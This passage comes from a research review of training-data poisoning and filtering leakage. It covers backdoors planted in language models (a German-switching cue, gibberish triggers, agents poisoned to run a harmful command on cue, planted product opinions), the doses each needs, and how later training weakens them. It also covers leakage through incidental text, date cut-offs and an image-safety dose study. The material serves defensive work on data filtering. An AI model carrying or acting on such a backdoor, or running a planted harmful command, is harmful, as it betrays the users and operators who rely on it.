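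The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects how many planted examples are needed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German on cue, reaching 80% success took between 50 and 90 planted examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. With 1,000 examples, reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number needed from 20 to 90, a larger effect than that of a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

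Further training can also remove what the planted documents taught. Ordinary text weakened the German backdoor slowly, but training that contradicted it worked much faster. After 100 examples of German questions answered in English, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched languages on cue less than 30% of the time. After 2,000 such examples, the rate was close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents install the gibberish behaviour in a freshly pretrained model, but they did not test whether it would survive realistic safety training, so 250 may not be enough for it to persist in a finished product.

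### Planted opinions in public comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied text more like natural leftover documents. They planted short comments that favoured one of two real rivals, such as one aircraft maker over another, and used no rare cue. The comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens, and the models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The team measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new statement when it favoured the promoted company than when the names were swapped. Models trained without the planted comments did so 52% to 55% of the time.

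Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the shares can be converted into amounts of planted text. The table lists three of the five model sizes, ordered by that amount. It gives shifts in percentage points before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
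| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
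| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the shift follows the amount of planted text much more closely than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were trained on about the same number of planted tokens and shifted by similar amounts, despite the tenfold difference in share. The other two model sizes fit this pattern. This extends the near-constant count to a different behaviour, but it has the same weakness, because the larger models were also trained on more text overall. The response is gradual, however. The smallest dose already had a small effect, and adding comments beyond about 3 million tokens had almost no further effect.

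Instruction tuning removed most of the shift in the larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. At the lowest dose, 60% and 21% remained. After tuning, the largest model's shift was between 2 and 3.5 points at every dose. With only 20 test questions per company pair, the differences between doses were too small to rank them. Most web text doesn't label who is speaking. Before tuning, comments without such labels had about as much effect as labelled ones, but after tuning they had no measurable effect on the two largest models.

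### A harmful action instead of gibberish

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, so the 250-document result doesn't show that the same dose could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more complex behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The planted documents linked a cue to a harmful command.

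The table gives results for the largest model after all later training. Success means the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Planted share | Planted documents | Type of cue | Requests with a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | Ordinary text | 92.7% |
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | Rare string | 10.5% |
| 0.01% | About 50,000 | Rare string | 0.8% |
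| 0.0005% | 2,500 | Rare string | 1.4% |

The two lowest doses come from one training run each, and the difference between them is probably noise. Hu and colleagues never tested the ordinary cue below 0.1%, so nobody knows how few documents the stronger version needs. Still, 2,500 documents had only a slight effect on this behaviour, whereas 250 were enough to reliably teach models to produce gibberish. The models in this experiment also had much more training afterwards, which may explain part of the difference.

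### Damage to general quality

Planted text can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this in models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using larger shares of planted text than most attack studies. If ε is the planted share, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is about:

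Δ = C × ε^a

Cutting the planted share to a tenth reduces the damage a hundredfold if a = 2, tenfold if a = 1, and about threefold if a = 0.5. Halder and colleagues prove that a would generally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the planted share around a single best solution. In their experiments, a was not a whole number, and it changed during training. At the end of training, both C and a were higher in larger models. The damage can therefore be greater in larger models at high shares but shrink faster as the share falls.

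To explain such exponents, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model in which each parameter depends only on the examples relevant to it. When data are ample, every parameter has many clean examples, which dilute the planted ones, but when data are scarce, a parameter may have almost no clean examples, so a single planted one can change it a lot. In one case, the exponent a is 1 with ample data and 0.5 with scarce data.

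They predict that in real language models, *a* starts near 1, then falls as small models train but rises as larger ones train. The link to language models rests on assumptions they have not yet established. Their power law in the planted share does not contradict the near-constant document count, because they measured average quality rather than a triggered behaviour.

### Do leftover documents resemble planted ones?

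All the documents in a poisoning experiment train the model to give one response to one cue, whereas the documents that a medical filter misses are spread over a whole field. A model should therefore need far more documents to learn the field from these leftovers than to learn a single response.

Variety in wording probably has the opposite effect. With the ordinary cue, the 4-billion-parameter agent of Hu and colleagues reached 92.7% success when the planted documents stated the association in many kinds of prose, but only 3.2% when they demonstrated it in conversations. Variety may not explain the whole gap, because stating a rule also differs from demonstrating it. But natural leftovers also come in many genres, and a pattern that recurs across them may generalise to new situations better than one that always appears in the same form. The leftovers most like planted documents are therefore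 those that differ in subject and style but repeat one pattern, such as stories in which AI systems turn against people.

A rare cue makes a backdoor easier to learn because the cue appears in no other context. The words in a leftover medical page also appear in many harmless pages, which teach the model other ways to continue them. It should therefore take more leftovers to change the model's behaviour, although rarity isn't essential. Hu and colleagues found that an ordinary cue worked better than a rare one, and Graf and colleagues' comments had no special cue. Behaviour learned without a cue can also affect more people. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* describes planted opinions that biased answers for anyone who asked about the two products concerned, whereas a backdoor has no effect until someone supplies its cue.

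A model should need more natural leftovers to learn the truth than poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, because leftovers are partly wrong and disagree with one another, while nothing else in the corpus contradicts the backdoor. The German experiments show how quickly direct contradiction can reverse what a model has learned. However, a filter removes corrections along with errors. In Halder and colleagues' terms, it moves the target domain from ample data towards scarce data, where one bad example has more influence. A filtered model might therefore learn a false claim from a leftover page, whereas an unfiltered model would also have been trained on many refutations of it.

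Planted documents are also written to teach, whereas leftover documents remain because a filter failed to recognise them. Many leftovers probably resemble the target domain only faintly, which should make each one less informative. Systematic misses are an exception and can be as informative as any document the filter removed.

Most of these differences suggest that each natural leftover document has less effect than a planted one. The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues is consistent with this. It may have left roughly 80,000 target documents in the corpus, over 300 times the 250 that taught models to produce gibberish, yet the model's fill-in score fell to about the level of guessing. Leaving only 250 would have required a recall of 99.994%. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall specifically against documents that an attacker designed to work in small numbers.

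Even among planted documents, the figure of 250 applies to only one behaviour, producing gibberish. About half a million planted tokens were enough to teach that reliably. A similar amount shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences by 11 points before tuning, and led the 4-billion-parameter agent to produce a harmful command on 1.4% of requests. No one has shown that a constant number describes every kind of unwanted data, and in one study of image models the effect depended on the share of unwanted data rather than the count.

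A residual count below 250 may also be unsafe. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, and their test could not detect a behaviour that had only begun to form. The smallest dose Graf and colleagues tested contained a sixteenth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, yet it was accompanied by a shift of three points. Even fewer documents can be enough when they all repeat a single text, since one of Wei and colleagues' models had largely memorised biographies after 16 copies.

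## Incidental mentions inside documents about other things

A document filter keeps or removes each text as a whole. A newspaper profile of a footballer may include two sentences on how surgeons repair a torn ligament, and a medical filter would normally keep the profile because nearly all of it is about football. The model then learns from those two sentences along with the rest. A filter could remove every document dedicated to medicine and still leave many incidental mentions of it in the corpus.

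Incidental mentions can add up to a large number of tokens. Suppose medical tokens make up 1% of the text in the 40% or so of documents where Rathi and Radford found only a few medical tokens. The 20.6 billion training tokens of Glarou and Jaggi's largest model would then include about 82 million incidental medical tokens, over three times the 23 million or so in the documents about medicine that their filter would miss. The 1% is an assumption, and some of the labels are probably wrong, but once a filter is strict, incidental mentions could easily contribute more medical tokens than missed documents do. Filtering individual tokens is one remedy.

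### Foreign languages in English corpora

The best measurements of what a model learns from incidental text come from studies of foreign-language text, because software can detect a French phrase in an English page fairly reliably. The main studies date from 2019 to 2023 and used models that are now obsolete.

An early case was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web documents in 2019. Rathi and Radford, who was first author of the GPT-2 paper, recount that some of these documents contained short snippets of French, such as the phrase "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" quoted by an English speaker. With the right prompts, the model could still produce basic French.

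In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over the lines of six English corpora and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. Non-English text made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data and 0.22% of T5's. T5's developers had already used a classifier to exclude pages that weren't in English.

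Models trained on these small shares still showed real ability in the languages. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested whether the models' internal activity distinguished nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, T5 did better in German and Portuguese than a version of BERT trained on many languages. RoBERTa did better in languages that were more common in its training data, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 across several tests. Its performance correlated less strongly with a language's similarity to English, at 0.26 to 0.35.

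These are only correlations, since Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the models on purely English text, which they consider nearly impossible to obtain at this scale. They also counted lines instead of documents, so the study doesn't separate incidental mentions from missed documents. Most of the foreign lines contained no English, and some may have come from entirely foreign pages that earlier filters had missed.

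### Removing translations from PaLM's training text

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, for text that mixed English with another language. They split the data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, each a document or a fragment of a long one. About 1.4% of these pieces contained text in two languages, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. They found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs across 44 languages, although nobody had added them to teach translation.

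Few of the mixed pieces contained translations. Of 100 English–French pieces that the team read, 20 contained translations and another 20 contained passages with related meanings, such as a summary in the other language. In 24 pieces, the English and French were unrelated text on the same web page. Another 21 only cited names or titles in the original language.

The amount of mixed text in a language also correlated strongly (0.94) with the amount of text written only in that language. If other subjects follow the same pattern, the most widely covered ones will also have the most incidental mentions.

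To find out what the model learned from this text, Briakou and colleagues trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each. They removed foreign text in three stages, keeping the number of examples constant. They first replaced examples containing translations with other bilingual text, then all bilingual text with text in a single foreign language, and finally all foreign text with English.

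The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no worked examples in the prompt. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No detected translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No detected bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
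| No detected foreign text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Text containing translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples, but removing it cut the smaller model's score by more than half and the larger model's by less than a tenth. The larger model could evidently learn to translate from weaker evidence, such as separate texts in English and French.

The last row is the closest to a filter that removes a whole target domain. The larger model kept nearly three quarters of its score after the team replaced all the foreign text they could detect. Part of its remaining translation ability probably came from foreign phrases the language classifier missed, and part from similarities between languages, since the model could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet. The experiment can't separate these two sources.

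Incidental text can also affect which prompts elicit an ability. Briakou and colleagues noticed that translations in web pages often followed labels such as "Français:", whereas researchers usually prompted models with "French:". Switching to the labels found in the data raised the full PaLM model's score for translating out of English by 14 points on another 100-point scale, mostly because the model now answered in the right language. If a filtered model learned a subject from text in an unusual format, a standard test could therefore underestimate what it knows.

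Learning a language, such as the Spanish in Shilov and colleagues' stories, is mostly general learning, but medicine also involves many specific facts. Passing mentions of medicine tend to cover what a general reader already knows, so a model could learn everyday medicine from them and still lack most specialist facts.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Even if a filter removed every sentence that stated a fact, the model might work the fact out from related text. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on many small observations that together imply a fact none of them states.

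In one task, the hidden fact was a city's identity. The team gave Paris a meaningless name, such as "City 50337", and did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training examples gave distances and compass directions between these cities and known ones, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. Each distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle shows which is right. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so no single example revealed the answer.

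After fine-tuning on about 5,000 examples per city, GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time. It could also use the answer in questions unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. When asked to pick the local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, it assigned 57% probability to the right one. The model had apparently inferred the location during training, because it essentially failed when the team put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and asked for an immediate answer.

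In another task, the models had to estimate from individual flips how often a coin landed heads. Distinguishing a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the right figure, but those trained on the 80% coin nearly always gave 80% a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did.

These tasks are much easier than inferring a fact from a filtered corpus. Every observation in the city task concerned the same few places and used the same names, and the dataset contained nothing else. When the team removed such names from a task about arithmetic functions, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline but did poorly overall. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They also didn't look for the smallest number of examples that would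 work, so the experiments don't establish a minimum dose.

Whether newer models do better matters more now. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, although they may differ in more than size. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour could then describe it. This extends the result from hidden facts to a model's own behaviour, but the fine-tuning data was still chosen to show one pattern. A filtered pretraining corpus would contain far more irrelevant text, though its variety might help a model connect the hints.

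### Grammar without direct examples

Research on grammar has tested indirect learning during pretraining itself. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) explains a distinction from the study of how children learn language. Direct evidence for a construction is an example of it in use, while indirect evidence is other text from which a learner could infer that the construction is correct. For example, a learner could learn from "the dog barks" that a verb agrees with its subject, and apply the rule to "the dog near the trees barks" without having seen a sentence with that structure.

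Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, removed direct examples of a construction from the training text and then tested models on that construction. They did this for a wide range of constructions, using both transformers and the older LSTMs. Both types of network generalised surprisingly well. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that accuracy fell relatively little even though the models were small and had little training data.

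In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), filtering out direct examples appeared to improve performance on forming questions and on when "want to" can become "wanna", though LSTMs got worse on "wanna". The improvements may have occurred because the removed sentences were unusually complex, which left text that was easier to learn from.

Grammar is relatively easy to learn indirectly because a few rules govern a vast number of sentences. A model that knows the rules for simple sentences already has most of what it needs for complex ones. The boiling point of a particular solvent or the name of a gene doesn't follow from general rules in the same way. Filtering should therefore work better against arbitrary facts than against skills that are also used in the retained domain.

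### Later events in models with a cut-off year

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain year, to study history or to test predictions without hindsight. The target domain is everything that happened after that year, and they filter documents mainly by date. Leaks are easy to recognise because a model with a 1930 cut-off should not be able to name the winners of the Second World War.

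*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine and colleagues also screened whole documents for anachronistic phrases with a classifier. Even so, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws of the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter model had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues write that such knowledge can get in through modern documents with the wrong date, or through later introductions and footnotes in old books. In the second case, the later knowledge is an incidental mention in a document that otherwise belongs in the corpus.

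Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the leakage in talkie and four other models, including their own TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They asked each model to explain 1,744 historical events and give the year of each. A modern language model graded the answers. The strict grade required the right year and correct information not already in the question, while the relaxed grade required only the information. The table covers the versions of the models tuned to answer questions, where these existed.

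| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

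The low scores for later events partly reflect the models' generally poor recall of facts. TimeCapsuleLLM could hardly have shown a leak, because it could not answer questions about its own period either. Only talkie provides a reasonably sensitive test. It passed the relaxed grade on about nine of 1,025 later events, roughly one sixtieth of its rate for earlier events. Some of those nine may be lucky guesses, since the question already describes the event.

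Leakage can also be uneven in ways that an average over all events doesn't show. The test gives a minor treaty the same weight as the New Deal, although later footnotes and misdated books are far more likely to mention the New Deal. A model can therefore have a low average despite solid knowledge of the most famous events, which Levine and colleagues noticed in conversation with talkie.

Some of the leaked knowledge may have come from training after pretraining. Talkie's developers used modern Claude models to grade its answers and generate practice conversations. Before this tuning, the model passed the relaxed grade on 0.3% of later events and 8.8% of earlier ones. Tuning raised its score about sixfold on earlier events and threefold on later ones, so tuning may mostly have made talkie better at expressing what it had already learned. But the later-event scores are based on only about three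 passing answers before tuning and nine after.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to likely sources. The model knew that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, a fact mentioned in a survey of American mineral resources in its training data. The survey series began in 1882, and the library catalogue had filed later volumes under that year. This is a clear example of an incidental mention, since few people would look in a mineral survey for European political history. An earlier version of the model also knew about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

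Other date-restricted models showed no leakage, but their tests were narrower. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested a series of models with recent cut-off years. When the answers fell within their training period, the models correctly answered 67 of 83 questions about US presidents and 76 of 80 about major events. None correctly named a later president or event. This suggests that the recent text was dated reliably, but two short sets of questions could easily miss an isolated leak.

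*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) is a Polish corpus of 6.7 billion tokens covering 1800 to 1918. Selecting documents by catalogue date had let in some that mentioned Hitler, so Kocur searched for modern words, copyright notices and later dates, and removed 3,733 documents, including some duplicates. Between 0.04% and 0.38% of the remaining text, or roughly 3 million to 26 million tokens, came from after 1918. Much of this was literary translation, such as a Polish version of Proust from the late 1930s, which probably contains little about later events. The share of text written after the cut-off can therefore overstate the dose of later knowledge, while counting only documents devoted to later events can understate it.

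Kocur's largest model was much worse at predicting later vocabulary than vocabulary from the period, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. However, the test used the same list of later terms as the search that cleaned the corpus, so it confirms that the model was seldom trained on those words but could miss later knowledge expressed in older language.

### How to compare scattered and concentrated text

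None of these studies establishes whether models learn more from a medical token in a medical article or in a story about football. A direct test would start with a corpus filtered of medical text at the token level and a fixed set of short medical passages. One version of the corpus would group the passages into medical documents, and another would scatter them one by one through unrelated documents. A third version without the passages would show how much the models learn about medicine from everything else.

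Using the same passages would keep the number of target tokens, the facts and the wording equal. The researchers would also need to control how far apart the passages appear during training, since spacing affects learning. Another version could present each passage as its own short document, which would separate the effect of spacing from that of the surrounding text.

Scattered passages could teach a model more or less per token than full articles do. In a medical article, earlier sentences make later ones easier to predict, so the model may need to store less in its weights than it would to predict a scattered passage. But an article also connects related facts, which may help the model use them in answers. If scattered passages teach about as much per token, a document filter can remove only some of this material without also removing harmless documents, whatever its threshold, and developers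 should estimate what remains by counting tokens instead of documents.

Briakou and colleagues kept the total amount of text constant when they replaced translations with other bilingual text, but they varied only the number of translations the model read, not their placement. Rathi and Radford's comparison of document and token filters doesn't isolate placement either, because the two filters differ in both how much medical text they leave and how it is arranged.

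## Whether the number or the share of leftover documents matters

In the earlier example of 410 million documents, a filter with 98% recall left 82,000 target documents in the corpus. With ten times as much text of the same kind, it would leave 820,000, but their share of the corpus would stay at 0.02%. If a model responds to the share, a developer can keep the same filter as the corpus grows. If it responds to the number, recall has to rise to 99.8% to keep that number at 82,000.

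Most studies can't tell these possibilities apart, because the number is the share multiplied by the size of the corpus, and a stricter filter lowers both. Researchers have to hold one of them fixed and change the other by changing the amount of harmless data. They also need to track how often the model sees each example. Suppose a corpus has N examples, a share p of them is on target, and the model processes B examples during training, counting repeats. Then:

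- Target examples in the corpus = N × p
- Exposures to target examples = B × p

A language model is usually trained on most of its pretraining documents about once, so its total number of exposures to leftover documents nearly equals the number of those documents. If training has a fixed length instead, exposures depend only on the share of leftover documents in the dataset.

### One image model, seven training sets

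The most direct test so far used images. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on seven sets of captioned images. The full set had 7.94 million synthetic images. LlavaGuard, an image safety classifier, labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, mostly for weapons, nudity, violence or sexual content. Another set excluded the unsafe images, two repeated them to make up 5% and 9.6% of the data, and three were smaller than the full set.

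Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images each, or 25.6 million images counting repeats. Each model then generated 10,000 images from the same prompts, and LlavaGuard classified those images. The exposure figures in the table follow from the share and the length of training.

| Corpus size | Unsafe share | Different unsafe images | Average times each appeared | Total unsafe exposures | Unsafe outputs |
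| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | – | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 3 | 310,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 96,000 | 13 | 1.3 million | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 2.5 million | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 26 | 310,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 256 | 310,000 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 2.5 million | 26.2% |

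In the four large sets, the rate of unsafe outputs rose with the unsafe share. Going from zero to a 1.2% share added four percentage points to the rate, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Filtering did not consistently lower image-quality scores.

With the share of unsafe images held at 1.2%, cutting the corpus from 8 million to 1 million images reduced the number of unsafe images from 96,000 to 12,100 but did not reduce the rate of unsafe outputs. The rate was 20.6% with the larger corpus and 21.5% with the smaller one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 100,000 images, 1,200 of them unsafe, the rate rose to 23.5%, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the small set's lack of variety.

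Friedrich and colleagues also compared corpora that each contained 96,000 unsafe images. Training on the corpus of 8 million images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs, compared with 26.2% for the corpus of 1 million. They conclude that, for a given length of training, the rate of unsafe outputs depends on the share of unsafe images rather than their number. If so, removing a fixed fraction of the unsafe images works equally well at both corpus sizes.

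### Exposures rose with the share

Total exposures could explain both results equally well. All three models with a 1.2% share had about 310,000 unsafe exposures. The model with 96,000 unsafe images in a small corpus had eight times as many exposures as the one with the same images in a large corpus. The two comparisons do show that the number of distinct unsafe images made little difference.

To separate the effect of share from that of exposures, the team trained another model for 200,000 steps on data with a 0.6% unsafe share. Between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, its exposures doubled to about 310,000, but unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share to 1.2% at 100,000 steps added 1.6 points, and raising it to 9.6% added 7.0 points.

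This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 0.6% model at 200,000 steps and the 1.2% model at 100,000 steps had equal exposures, and their rates were 18.8% and 20.0%. Both rates come from a sample of 4,000 prompts, so the 1.2-point gap has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The 0.6% model stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at every checkpoint from 112,500 steps onwards, which makes the gap more believable, but there was only one 0.6% model.

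Longer training by itself also lowers the measured rate. For the model with no unsafe training images, the rate fell from 33.5% after 25,000 steps to 15.6% after 100,000. Nobody trained that model for 200,000 steps, so a further decline could have masked some effect of the extra exposures. But its rate had almost levelled off by 100,000 steps, so a large hidden effect is unlikely.

### How far the result holds

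The effect appeared only with adversarial prompts, which are written to make the model produce something unsafe. On the 9,000 adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 18.3% with no unsafe training images to 29.2% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. On the other 1,000 prompts, about 1% of outputs were unsafe whatever the training data. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

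Three other safety classifiers gave different absolute rates but ranked the large-corpus models with 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe images in the same order. Tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion parameters changed little, with rates of 16.3% for no unsafe images and 19.7% for a 1.2% share. Retraining with a second random seed changed the rates at 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% unsafe images by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

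A larger check, which combined five training seeds with five image-generation seeds, gave less consistent results. The rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% with no unsafe training images (average 17.7%), and from 20.6% to 22.9% with a 1.2% share (average 21.8%). The averages are far enough apart to show a real effect. But the true spread is uncertain because the first row and first column contain the same five numbers in both published grids, which may be a copying error.

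The total share is also a crude measure of dose, because some kinds of unsafe images had more effect than others. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the four points that the first 1.2% added. Nudity made up 27.9% of the images and accounted for 1.8 points.

### Unsafe images from safe training data

The 16.6% floor is larger than any increase from the unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues first checked whether LlavaGuard had missed unsafe images by keeping only those that all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data, and the floor fell to 13.6%. Part of that drop may be noise or an effect of corpus size. When both sets had 769,000 images, the stricter filter lowered the rate only from 15.3% to 13.8%.

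They also point out that only 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers, which they consider far too few to explain the floor. That argument is weak on its own, because 1.0% is about 80,000 images, and 96,000 unsafe images added four points in the main experiment. The strict filter is better evidence, because it removed all of those images and many more, yet most of the floor remained.

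A model trained on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe had a floor of 23.1%, so synthetic training images weren't the cause either. The 23.1% is higher than the 20.6% for the synthetic set with its unsafe images left in. The choice of safe data can therefore matter more than whether a small share of unsafe images remains.

The text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers for the image model, had more influence. It was already trained on other data and did not change during the experiment. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, lowered the floor to 9.6%. Ordinary CLIP lowered it only to 14.7%, so the safety training accounts for about five points of the seven-point drop. Unsafe training images still added 3.4 points with SafeCLIP.

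Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the image model composes unsafe pictures from safe parts. For example, a model that has learned people, knives and red liquid from harmless pictures could combine them into a violent scene. Chance also plays a role, because when the team generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, 40% of the prompts produced unsafe images in only some attempts, and only 2% produced unsafe images every time.

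The case for this account rests on ruling out alternatives, because nobody tested it directly by removing the safe parts and retraining the model. When the team tried to remove an "unsafe" direction from the encoder's output, the rate rose from 15.6% to 16.8%, but this rules out only one simple way an encoder could carry unsafe concepts. Training also used DINOv2, an existing image network, to compare generated images with real ones, and the model may have picked up some knowledge from it. The experiment also cannot show how many of the flagged outputs were false alarms. A model that had seen no unsafe images had a rate of 33.5% early in training, which suggests that the classifier sometimes flags badly formed pictures.

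Later fine-tuning can raise the rate even when the new data is safe. After fine-tuning on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe, the rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% in the model with no unsafe training images, and from 26.4% to 32.2% in the model with a 9.6% share. Filtering still helped, but it lowered the rate by 6.9 points instead of 9.8. The rates may have risen because the fine-tuned models draw more realistic pictures of whatever a prompt describes.

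### Training length and the range of doses

These results seem to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, even as their share of the training text fell more than twentyfold. Training length explains part of the conflict. Souly and colleagues trained longer on larger corpora, so the number of exposures stayed the same while the share fell. In the main image experiment, training length was fixed, so exposures rose and fell with the share. A rule based only on the number of exposures would fit both sets of results, except for the 0.6% run.

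Fixed-length training gives a similar result with text. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models for 100 steps on sets of 50, 100 or 200 examples, some of which showed compliance with harmful requests. They scored each model by how far its weights had moved in the direction typical of harmful training. The share of harmful examples explained 92% to 97% of the variation in this score, and their number explained 61% to 76%. But because training length was fixed, the number of times a model saw harmful examples again rose with their share. The score is also a ratio of harmful to total change, which made it likely to follow the share.

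The doses also differ. One language model's training data contained 250 planted documents, while among the image models with any unsafe exposures, the lowest count after the standard 100,000 steps was about 150,000. The number of exposures may determine whether a model learns a behaviour at all, and the share may determine how often the model shows that behaviour afterwards. If so, doubling the number of exposures at the same share would have little effect on an image model that has already learned to draw nudity.

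Many exposures aren't always enough for a model to learn a fact. Gu and colleagues found that their models learned hardly any facts from documents that made up less than a certain share of the training data, even with much longer training. If the cause is competition for capacity, as they suggest, it would not stop a model from learning a backdoor, because learning one response to one cue needs almost no capacity.

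### Rare cues and contrary examples

Adding more clean text doesn't give a model examples of a different response to a rare cue. But safe images can offset the effect of unsafe ones, because their captions probably share many words with adversarial prompts. The relevant measure may therefore be the share of unsafe examples among those that resemble the prompt, rather than in the whole corpus.

That local share can be large even when the overall share is tiny. *Nightshade* (2023), which describes an attack on image models, reports that only 0.1% of a typical training set relates to "dog" and 0.04% to "fantasy". Someone who wants to change how a model draws dogs therefore has to outweigh only the other dog pictures.

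Adding clean data can strengthen a model's response to a cue. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model that always answered in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the second model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone did not produce this effect. The effect therefore grew even though the number of poisoned lists stayed the same and their share fell from 100% to under 5%.

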